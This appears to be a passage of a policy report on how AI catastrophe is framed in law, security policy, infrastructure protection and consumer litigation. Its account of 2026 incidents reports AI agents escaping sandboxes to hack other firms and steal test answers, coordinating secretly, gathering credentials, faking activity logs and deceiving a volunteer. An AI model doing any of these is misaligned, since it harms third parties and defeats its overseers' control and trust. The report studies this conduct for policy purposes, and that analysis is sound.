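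The warning takes up one sentence, after longer passages on deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* ("Working together for a fair and reasonable global AI governance system"), on *Qiushi*'s website (2026), reproduces the recommendations, which are much less dramatic than the warning. They include keeping AI under human control at all times and setting "red lines", but do not specify where the lines should be. Another is that countries begin with less sensitive projects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, to build trust. The text does not call for slower development, and it objects to governments stretching the idea of national security to cover AI.

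### The five elements in Brussels and Beijing

| Element | AI Act and Code of Practice | *Qiushi* essay |
|---|---|---|
| The AI itself is the source | Yes, including misalignment and power-seeking | Yes, through goals people did not expect |
| Everyone could be harmed | Possible but not required | Yes, as a threat to human survival |
| The harm cannot be undone | Mentioned as one possible feature of a systemic risk | Implied |
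| It may begin before release | Yes in the code, but lawyers dispute the Act's reach | Not clearly |
| No known method reliably prevents it | Only partly: the code calls finding effective methods "an evolving challenge" | Only partly: existing assessments cannot easily predict what advanced agents can do |

The essay keeps the scale of the original concern, which European law leaves optional. But a Chinese developer could ignore the essay without breaking any law. A European regulator can demand documents about a model's tendency to resist correction without mentioning extinction, and can fine a company that refuses to provide them.

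Campaigners in Brussels who want stronger rules can work with existing duties, by pressing the AI Office to hire more evaluators or to reject a weak risk assessment. In China, it matters more whether the drafters of any future AI law take their wording from the framework's description of AI seeking power or from the older, vaguer demand that technology be controllable.

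## AI catastrophe as a national security threat

Many people in Washington and London who fear an AI catastrophe have tried to stretch national security to cover AI, which the *Qiushi* essay objects to governments doing. Defence and intelligence agencies have money, legal powers and long practice in preparing for unlikely disasters. But they also tend to look for an enemy, whereas the original concern is about AI that its own makers cannot control.

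### Securing a nation and securing humanity

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) summarises the theory of securitisation that Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in 1998. In this theory, someone with authority declares that a danger threatens the survival of something valuable (the "referent object") and asks for measures beyond ordinary politics. An audience then accepts or rejects the claim. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) stresses that the audience must both believe in the threat and tolerate the extraordinary response. Officials can securitise something harmless and ignore something deadly, so securitisation does not show whether a danger is real.

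The referent object, meaning whatever is said to be under threat, is usually a nation. Buzan and Wæver later used the term macrosecuritisation for cases where it is something larger, such as humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells put the 2023 extinction statement in this category. The choice of referent object affects the remedy, because a nation in danger normally arms itself, keeps secrets and tries to stay ahead of its rivals, while a danger to everyone calls for joint restraint among rivals.

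The political scientist Nathan Sears studied which of these framings tends to prevail. In *Existential security*, Sears (2020) proposed a security policy centred on the survival of humanity. In his doctoral thesis, he examined why the great powers had treated some dangers as threats to everyone and not others. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, lists nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter among the successes, and international control of atomic energy, climate change, biodiversity loss and AI itself among the failures. Sears concluded that the failures happened mainly because, when the national framing dominates, rivalry leads great powers to put their own strength before the survival of humanity.

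Atomic energy is the classic case. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, under which countries would hand all dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which discuss why the plan failed. According to one, the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. According to others, secrecy and domestic politics also contributed.

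Sears's argument has some weak points. Belfield doubts that the treaty banning biological weapons was a success, because the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since countries that already distrust each other will probably describe a new technology in national terms. The national framing may therefore be a result of the rivalry that prevents agreement. Uchaev and Kvartalnov, in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, offer another explanation, that policymakers tend to "eternalize" threats to humanity (roughly, to treat them as permanent conditions instead of emergencies). With so few cases, Sears's pattern is better evidence that national framings are dangerous than that they always fail.

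### The argument for a security frame

People who recommend the security frame usually reason as follows:

1. States act fastest on threats to national security.
2. Advanced AI threatens national security.
3. What states do in response will also make a catastrophe less likely.
4. People who fear a catastrophe should therefore present it as a threat to national security.

Advocates often leave the third step unstated, although the conclusion does not follow without it.

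Security agencies can move quickly once they have decided to, but American practitioners complain about delay. In a 2026 survey, 59 percent of respondents named speed of response as one of the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, *AI and the Future of National Security*, 2026). One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that getting one state to act is still easier than starting with a treaty. Countries gave up their biological weapons programmes for national security reasons before they negotiated the ban.

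Faster state action helps only if it reduces the risk. In its AI strategy of January 2026, quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the Pentagon wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It used the vocabulary of people who worry about misalignment to justify moving faster.

The second step, that advanced AI threatens national security, is the easiest to defend. Loss of control over AI could kill everyone, including every American, so it is a national threat even though the danger is global. A state that wants a monopoly on force also has its own reasons to fear AI it cannot control. However, states mean different things by security, so two governments could both call AI a security threat and have different dangers in mind. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares the United States, the European Union and China, and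 finds that Chinese policy treats threats as challenges to social stability and national development.

Most of the disagreement is about the third step. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give examples of measures that a state takes for selfish reasons but that protect everyone. If the United States makes AI companies guard their models' weights against Chinese spies, terrorists will also find the weights harder to steal. If it makes developers limit what their models can do in biology, everyone is safer from engineered diseases. But a state that fears a rival may also militarise AI, spend more on the race and take less care. It might bomb the rival's data centres to stop it from finishing a system that would give it a decisive advantage.

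Companies can also use the national security frame. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that treating AI leadership as a matter of national security creates "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation", because it turns a policy choice into a question of national survival. When the US government asked for comments on its AI Action Plan in 2025, Amazon replied that policies enabling "technological dynamism and open markets" would best serve American security. Advocates who persuade officials that AI is a security matter therefore still have to persuade them that restraint would make the country more secure.

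### Evading human control in the 2023 executive order

The frame had an early success in the United States. Five months after the extinction statement, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that defined a "dual-use foundation model". This was a large general-purpose model that performed well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks:

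- making it much easier for non-experts to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

The last example brought a central part of the original concern into an American presidential order, although the phrase does not specify whether the model or a person using it does the evading. Even before release, companies had to tell the government when they were training such a model or planned to, how they protected its weights, and what they found when they tested it for dangerous behaviour. Until officials set a better criterion, these requirements applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure California later adopted in SB 53.

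The legal basis for Biden's executive order on AI was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence. This looks like the exceptional measures that securitisation theory predicts, but most of the order reads like ordinary regulation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded the themes in 25 American texts on AI, including the order and a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president. "Regulation" made up 20 percent of the codes in the order and 3 percent in the commission's report. "Militarization" made up under 2 percent in the order and nearly 11 percent in the report, which mentioned China 696 times.

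The order required companies to report dangers but not to stop developing a dangerous model. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty. A president can act quickly by using a security power that needs no new law, but the next president can reverse the decision as easily.

### From "Situational Awareness" to "Superintelligence Strategy"

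The best-known attempt to present advanced AI as a national security matter is *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner expected AI to automate AI research soon and produce superintelligence within a few years. He wrote that "the United States must win" and predicted that the American government would have to take charge of AI development, as it had with the atomic bomb.

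Aschenbrenner took misalignment seriously. He argued that a lead of one or two years over China would let the United States spend perhaps six extra months making superintelligence safe, while a lead of one or two months would not. On this view, racing would give the United States time for safety work later.

Critics answer that a country that believes its survival depends on staying ahead will not want to give up its lead for safety work. The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb and continued after Germany surrendered. The lead may also be smaller than it looks. Hatz describes the philosopher Toby Ord's study of how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project. Ord concludes that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind, leaving very little time for safety work. Critics also complain that Aschenbrenner dismissed a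 pause in a few words, then used the race with China as a reason nobody could pause.

Aschenbrenner's defenders reply that an international pause has little political support, and that security officials may be the only people who can persuade a sceptical Republican administration. This is a serious political argument, but it does not follow that the officials would slow down once persuaded.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The center had published the extinction statement two years earlier. The paper lists loss of control third among the threats, after strategic competition and terrorism. Its section on loss of control is recognisably about the original concern, with headings on the erosion of control, "unleashed" AI agents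 and AI that improves AI.

The strategy's main proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the cold-war doctrine of mutual assured destruction. As Hatz explains, each power would be able to attack the others' critical AI infrastructure, so none would dare to seek dominance through superintelligence. The other two parts are keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and making the United States more competitive.

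An important advantage of the proposal over Aschenbrenner's is that deterrence could slow the most dangerous projects even if governments do not agree about the risk of extinction. A government that does not believe in misalignment still has a reason to stop a rival from building superintelligence, and the rival has a reason to hold back.

Deterrence would work only if each side could see what the other was doing, and several works in Hatz's review note that AI is much harder to detect than nuclear weapons. An attack on a data centre could also start a war. And deterrence has to keep working indefinitely. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) calls long-term reliance on nuclear weapons "a recipe for catastrophe". A forum summary, *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, explains that the chance of failure in any one year may be low enough for each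 generation to accept, although the cumulative chance eventually becomes very high. AI might follow the same pattern if each further step looked fairly safe and very profitable.

### The renaming of the British and American institutes

Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and in 2025 they dropped the word "safety" from the institutes' names.

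| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | AI Safety Institute | US AI Safety Institute |
| Name since 2025 | AI Security Institute (February) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June) |
| Original mandate | Test advanced models for dangerous capabilities, effects on society and loss of control | Research AI safety, test models and write guidelines |
| Mandate at renaming | Serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime; no focus on bias or free speech | Voluntary standards; tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks; assessment of rival countries' AI; opposition to burdensome foreign regulation |
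| Later work | A £15 million fund for alignment research (July 2025); a warning to the prime minister about misalignment (November 2026) | Published evaluations of Chinese models, including DeepSeek's (from September 2025) |

In its first mission statement, the British institute promised to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity". When the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the new name, his examples of serious risks all involved people misusing AI, and he added a team on criminal misuse. The change of name reduced the institute's work on bias more than its work on loss of control. The institute still started the alignment fund within six months, and its directors later sent Andy Burnham their warning about misalignment. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also cite a security incident report from the institute among the cases in summer 2026 in which AI models broke through their limits.

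The content changed much more in Washington. When he announced the change, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The centre kept its voluntary agreements with AI companies and still tests models for dangerous capabilities, but its new mandate named "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons and did not mention loss of control. Its evaluations of Chinese models compare their performance and security with those of American models, which is useful to a government competing with China over AI.

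The two cases suggest that the word "security" has very little effect by itself. British staff used it as cover for much of the work they were already doing, while an American minister saw it as cover for regulation and rejected it.

### What 111 security practitioners fear most

The survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues shows how people in the security field rank these dangers. The Institute for Security and Technology ran it between 30 April and 15 July 2026, with help from the Forecasting Research Institute and funding from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence. The researchers invited 350 people through professional networks and recommendations. Of the 111 who completed the survey, 87 percent were current or former US government staff. Each respondent received $150.

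Respondents chose the three biggest AI threats to American national security from a list. These came top:

| Threat | Share ranking it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons | 72% |
| Automated disinformation | 51% |
| Cybersecurity weaknesses in AI systems | 39% |
| Humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems | 39% |

The last of these is the closest to loss of control, but it describes people handing over decisions rather than an AI system resisting them, so a respondent worried about an escaping model might not have chosen it. The question also asked about threats to one country, which makes hostile states and terrorists the natural answers.

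The same people gave a surprisingly high median estimate, 33 percent, when the researchers asked directly about the chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) describes such a loss of control as a situation with no way to regain it. The middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent. About a quarter of respondents put the chance of AI killing more than 10 million people before 2050 at 10 percent or higher, but a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 percent.

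Many respondents therefore seem to think that people could permanently lose control of AI and survive. This should help those who want security officials to take loss of control seriously, but officials who use the term may not accept the extinction claim.

The results probably overstate how worried the security community is, because people who already care about AI risk were more likely to be invited and to answer. The researchers acknowledge this bias and also note that they did not vary the order of the options. But the survey closed before companies disclosed the escapes of summer 2026, and those disclosures might have raised the estimates.

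The responses also show how little the concern has changed policy. Only 56 respondents estimated both the risk of catastrophe and the highest risk they thought society should accept for the sake of AI leadership, and 61 percent of them put the actual risk at or above their own limit. Respondents also said that the government had no procedure for acting on a warning sign of lost control.

### How two framings can lower safety standards

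*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) is mainly about how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West, who work at the AI Now Institute and do not share the fear that AI will cause human extinction, argue that talk of an arms race and of existential risk together lower the standards that dangerous technology has to meet.

The argument starts with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped invent modern risk analysis. Starr thought experts should estimate a risk and society should decide, through its democratic institutions, how much of it to accept. Engineers then had to show that a particular system stayed within that limit. At the strictest level of one common standard, a safety function may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

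Nobody has set such limits for AI, so companies and AI safety organisations have proposed their own. Khlaaf and Myers West think the two framings reinforce each other. Claims about AI's future power make it seem vital to get it before China does, and the race then makes ordinary testing look like a dangerous delay. Evaluators measure a model's general abilities rather than its reliability for a particular job, such as choosing military targets. "Safety" comes to mean a speculative worry about what AI might want, which politicians can dismiss. Khlaaf and Myers West cite JD Vance's remark that nobody will win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety".

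The argument is convincing about the arms race but less so about existential risk. Many people who fear extinction want to slow AI development, and Miotti and Wasil's proposed cap on computing power would be much stricter than any limit in force. Khlaaf and Myers West also described AI acting autonomously against its makers' wishes as speculative, but the escapes of 2026 have made that description out of date.

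Starr's method could help people who fear extinction make their case. During the cold war, he suggested a limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. A 1 percent chance of extinction within 50 years works out at an average of two deaths a year for every 10,000 people, twice that limit. Someone who considers extinction unlikely could still conclude that AI development fails this standard.

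### Secrecy and the hostile user

Starr's way of setting limits requires public information, which security agencies are good at withholding. *High vs. Low AGI* points out that they can classify information and decide who takes part in a programme. Some secrecy clearly helps, such as keeping a company from publishing the weights of a model that can design a pathogen. But if a model deceives its developers and the government classifies the finding, researchers at other companies cannot check whether their own models do the same. Khlaaf and Myers West warn that military classification would add to the corporate secrecy already surrounding these systems. Hatz reports that secrecy in the early nuclear age damaged both discussion inside governments and the trust they needed to cooperate.

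The frame also draws attention to the wrong culprit. In the 25 texts that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded, "militarization" appeared with "adversary" 18 times and never with "catastrophic", which appeared with "control" 41 times. The selection is small, but American writers seem to discuss military rivalry and catastrophe largely in separate passages.

A company can keep a model away from hostile users by vetting its customers, guarding the model's weights and screening its staff, and a security agency can check that it has done so. These precautions assume that the model is safe when authorised people use it. If the model is misaligned, authorised users may be the people in greatest danger at first.

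## AI catastrophe as a threat to critical infrastructure

United States federal law defines critical infrastructure as physical or virtual systems so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. Examples include power grids, hospitals, water supplies and communications networks. Infrastructure officials focus on keeping these services running, so they prepare for storms and equipment failures as well as hackers, while national security officials look for an enemy. A campaigner worried about losing control of AI can therefore talk to infrastructure officials about a blackout caused by AI without blaming a hostile state.

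### What the label brings

The US government divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors and assigns a federal agency to each, such as the Department of Energy for power. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, coordinates the agencies' work. A 2022 law requires operators to report major cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026).

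This gives officials much of what they need before they can act, but it does not make them act quickly. *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rule for Critical Infrastructure* (Inside Privacy) explains that the reporting duty begins only when CISA's detailed rule takes effect. Congress wanted the rule by autumn 2025, but it had still not been issued on 4 September 2026, according to *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026).

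### Blackouts as the visible form of losing control

Legislators have put catastrophic AI risk in familiar terms by linking it to infrastructure. SB 1047 did this in its list of critical harms, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill lists threats to critical infrastructure alongside loss of control, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, defines a catastrophic risk as one reasonably likely to cause "large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services", serious damage to national security, or large-scale harm to human life. Lord Clement-Jones, who proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, wanted to halt a "runaway system before it can compromise our critical national infrastructure", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only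 solves half the problem' with national security*.

A minister can picture a hospital without electricity much more easily than an AI system with the wrong goals. But describing AI catastrophe as a threat to critical infrastructure treats loss of control mainly as a cause of blackouts. A misaligned system that needed electricity would have a good reason to keep the power grid working, so people could lose control of it while essential services ran normally.

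Before July 2026, officials discussing AI and infrastructure mostly focused on threats from hackers and careless customers. In May, CISA (2026) and allied agencies published guidance for organisations adopting AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In June, a House subcommittee held a hearing on AI and infrastructure. Its chairman's opening statement was about AI strengthening cyber defences and enabling more sophisticated attacks (House Homeland Security Committee, *Subcommittee Chairman Ogles Opens Hearing on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

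### The incidents of summer 2026

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. The company had been testing how well the models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents escaped that environment and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

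OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem to May, when agents in training first reached the internet without permission and left messages for one another. An OpenAI team saw some of this at the time, but the people who dealt with a related outage in July did not realise how serious it was. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, about a week after the agents gained wide access to Hugging Face.

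The agents had a narrow aim. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from this unsolved group. Most agents already had the right answer through cheating. They kept going because they had read that the grader would also check how they found it, but OpenAI's version did not. The agent that ignored the moved coin had made a similar mistake, but it could not attack another company.

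Other developers soon disclosed cases of their own:

- Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations. Its models did not have to escape, because someone had left internet access on by mistake. One model reasoned that its next step would be a real attack, then decided that the setting was staged and went ahead.
- The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 17 unauthorised actions in its own tests, 15 by an Anthropic model and two by an OpenAI model. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to press a volunteer into accepting malicious code.
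- Meta reported that a model had hacked another company during testing, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026).
- Google confirmed three cases from May only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them, as the software developer Simon Willison notes. Its model stopped each time once it determined that the systems were real.

The companies and the institute have confirmed these events, but several claims about them are unsettled. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode saying that OpenAI saw red flags and "continued business as usual". The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation but had agreed not to examine the company's safeguards or its response, so they could not settle this. Mission Local also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in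 May. The attorneys general of Alabama and California have opened investigations. None of the disclosed cases damaged a power grid, hospital or water supply, but Public Citizen warned in its *Congressional Open Letter* (2026) that such operations put critical infrastructure at risk. It later joined a lawsuit that cites AI cyberattacks.

### Cyberattack, loss of control or both

OpenAI first called the Hugging Face attack an "unprecedented cyber incident". By late August it was also describing the agents' actions as "misaligned" and the incident as a "warning shot". In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) placed the OpenAI, Anthropic and British cases at level 2 on its 0-to-5 loss-of-control scale. IST thought the agents were trying to finish their tasks rather than pursue any broader goal. OpenAI later reported that some agents had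 stopped working on their own tasks and begun collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group, which complicates IST's reading. The theory of instrumental convergence predicts this kind of resource acquisition, though in this case it was small in scale and there was no sign of a plan to take power.

Members of Congress used both descriptions, sometimes in the same letter. Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, wrote to OpenAI about models "autonomously attacking" another company. They then discussed the limits of guardrails against "misuse", although nobody had misused the models (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). Ramirez also signed a longer letter from 29 House Democrats, who called the attack a "cybersecurity incident" but also "no ordinary" one, and asked whether any model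 had tried to undermine OpenAI's control over future models (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

LaCasse reports that Senator Josh Hawley planned an inquiry into "AI models going rogue" through a subcommittee on disaster management. The White House kept its focus on cybersecurity and invited the companies to discuss a voluntary testing framework, but had not published the details by early September.

How the attack was described had legal consequences in California. Jonathan Snow of the state's emergency office told legislators on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson added that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Arnold and Llerena (2026) had reached the same conclusion more cautiously in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Nobody had died or been injured, so only SB 53's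 clause on deception could apply, and there was no public evidence that the agents had hidden their activity. METR later found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That strengthens the argument that the deception clause applies, but officials would still have to show that the incident revealed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

### The Lieu-Moran kill-switch bill

On 23 July, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill to let the government order an AI system shut down. The draft text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would place this power in the part of the Homeland Security Act that governs CISA. The bill would apply to a system that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the company offers it to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it.

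These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop the system, cut off users or shut it down completely. They would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which means any of the following:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
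- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by disobeying instructions in a setting related to critical infrastructure.

After such an incident, the secretary of homeland security could order anything from suspending one user to a full shutdown. An appeal to the secretary would not delay the order, and a company that disobeyed could owe up to $20 million a day.

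Three of the four kinds of incident require no injury or damage, so the bill would let officials act much earlier than SB 53's thresholds suggest. Lieu argues that the government needs a procedure because it had to improvise in June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) includes very different reasons for supporting the bill. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network expects that a good way to stop AI systems will let American AI develop faster. Connor Leahy of ControlAI calls the bill a great step but says more work is needed on the risk of human extinction.

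Lieu's office also presents the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face attack, but the bill might not have covered that attack. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face's announcement. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", though a lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents got out. The model that did most of the damage was for internal research only, so it would probably fall outside the bill anyway. The secretary could correct this by rule, since the bill requires a yearly update of its definitions.

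### When the attacker is the developer's own model

Cybersecurity law is usually written for cases where the attacker is an outsider and the victim reports the attack. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) says the federal reporting duty falls on companies that "become victims". In July, OpenAI was both the source of the attack and one of its victims, because the agents had also broken into the company's research systems.

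| Law or proposal | Who has the main duty | Does the July attack count? |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 federal reporting law | The victim | Possibly, once the rule is in force, with OpenAI reporting as a victim of its own models |
| SB 53 | The developer | No, according to California's emergency office |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A developer that sells access to the model | Arguably not, because it began in a test |
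| FRONTIER Act | The developer | Probably, because loss of control is reportable even without injuries |
| Sobel's amendment | The data centre operator | Probably not, because no essential service failed |

Another difficulty, seen in Britain, is that officials normally class a facility as critical national infrastructure to keep it running, while measures against AI catastrophe may require shutting it down. Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026) records Sobel pointing out in the Commons that data centres now have this status but that the government has no power to "pull the plug" on them. His amendment would have required data centres to install shutdown equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. It mentioned "superintelligent AI" only as one subject of a six-monthly report to Parliament.

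The government rejected the kill switch in September, arguing that switching off a model in Britain would achieve little if the same system remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This objection is good if copies are already running abroad, but weaker if the dangerous system is in a British data centre. In October ministers proposed their own clause on AI cyber incidents. In a critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) interprets the clause as allowing officials to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

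### Emergency plans for a loss of control

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) found that the US government's National Preparedness Report included no AI-related risks. They recommended plans with set triggers, regular drills, a hotline staffed by AI specialists, and inspectors based inside AI companies. They also wanted clearer responsibilities, because an AI emergency could spread across departmental boundaries. A system of 16 sectors with separate lead agencies is poorly suited to such an emergency.

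*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* describes what a response might involve. An escaped system needs data centres, networks and power, and to operate worldwide it would also need factories and robots. Officials would contain it by cutting these off, though cutting off power would mean accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. They would then have to remove every hidden copy before turning anything back on, or the problem could start again.

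Infrastructure protection usually aims to prevent blackouts, but here the government itself would be causing one. The kill-switch bill directs the secretary to consider whether shutdown measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. That is sensible in most emergencies, but it could make officials hesitate when delay is most dangerous. The decision would be easier if hospitals had independent power and cities had food reserves, which would also help in an ordinary blackout.

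Recovery plans don't help if people cannot regain control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* therefore recommends strengthening infrastructure in advance, for example with physical switches that only people can operate, so that recovery would be very expensive rather than impossible. An AI system would then have to rely on less certain methods, such as persuading the operators. In the British tests, the volunteer noticed that the agent was trying to deceive them and refused to hand over the code. A more capable system might be more convincing, and it would need to persuade only one operator.

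## AI catastrophe as a consumer-protection problem

Consumer-protection law bars businesses from treating the public unfairly, lying about what they sell or selling dangerous goods. Unlike the kill-switch bill and the FRONTIER Act, it already exists. Every American state has a general consumer-protection statute, which the attorney general can use against technologies that legislators didn't know about when they wrote it. In many states, private plaintiffs can also sue under it.

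A plaintiff does not always have to establish how likely extinction is. If a company told customers that its model could not reach the internet, and the model did, a judge can find the claim false without hearing from an expert on superintelligence. The question of extinction is harder to avoid when a plaintiff asks for more than compensation or a fine, as four nonprofits did in November 2026 when they asked a court to halt development of the most advanced AI.

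### Unfair practices, deception and defective products

Lawyers can choose between three main theories, which require different evidence.

| Theory | What a plaintiff usually has to show | Example involving a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair or unlawful practice | The business broke another law, or did harm that outweighs the benefits | A company keeps building systems that it cannot control |
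| Deception | The business made a claim likely to mislead ordinary customers | A company advertises a model as safe when it knows otherwise |
| Product liability | A defect in the product injured someone | A model disables a hospital's computers and a patient dies |

When a company's chief executive has repeatedly warned about the dangers of AI in television interviews, it is difficult to accuse the company of hiding them. But the same interviews strengthen a claim of unfairness, because they suggest that the company knew the risk and went ahead.

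### The lawsuit of 12 November 2026

The four nonprofits are Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

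1. recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems
2. developing artificial general intelligence, which would match people at most mental work, or superintelligence
3. deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
4. deploying systems that hack other people's computers
5. deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

A company could do the first two without ever releasing a model, so the lawsuit covers dangers that begin before release.

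The plaintiffs want the court to bar each company from developing or deploying systems more capable than its best system on the day they sued, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). They also want the court to stop AI systems from independently conducting or directing research into more capable ones. Companies could still release new models that were cheaper or faster but no more capable. If a company's best system that day was for internal use only, the order would arguably let the company release it.

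In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the nonprofits state the extinction claim outright, writing that the companies see intolerably high odds of extreme devastation, including "the deaths of literally every human being on the planet". They describe a runaway process that would leave AI impossible to control, and argue that the companies know of "no reliable method" to control their systems. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the nonprofits also warn of a permanent loss of control. These claims cover all five elements of the original concern, which no law or summit declaration since 2023 does.

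Public Citizen's press release, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), is milder than the complaint. Its headline refers to AI systems that "Proliferate Bioweapons and Cyberattacks" but does not mention extinction or loss of control. A press officer may have thought bioweapons and cyberattacks were easier to picture, or that politicians would more readily support action on them, but the headline alone does not establish the motive. The Associated Press and Reuters still quoted a line from the complaint about products "that could kill us all".

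### The executives' warnings as evidence

Much of the complaint's introduction consists of remarks by people who run the companies or have a stake in them:

- Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, predicted in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and that there would be great companies in the meantime.
- Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent.
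- Elon Musk, head of SpaceX, spoke of "civilization destruction".
- Google DeepMind published a paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".
- Mark Zuckerberg, head of Meta, listed keeping control over superintelligence among his concerns.

This is a clever use of the evidence because a defendant that calls the risk of extinction science fiction has to explain why its chief executive takes it seriously. The plaintiffs also do not have to rely only on outside experts whom the companies could dismiss as alarmists.

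However, the quotations are less damaging than they look. Altman's remark is more than ten years old and sounds partly like a joke. Swenson notes that Amodei also gave a 75 percent chance of things going well, and "really, really badly" could include outcomes that most people survive. Zuckerberg described a problem to be managed and did not predict a disaster. A judge may conclude that the executives were speculating about the technology as a whole rather than admitting to a fault in their own products.

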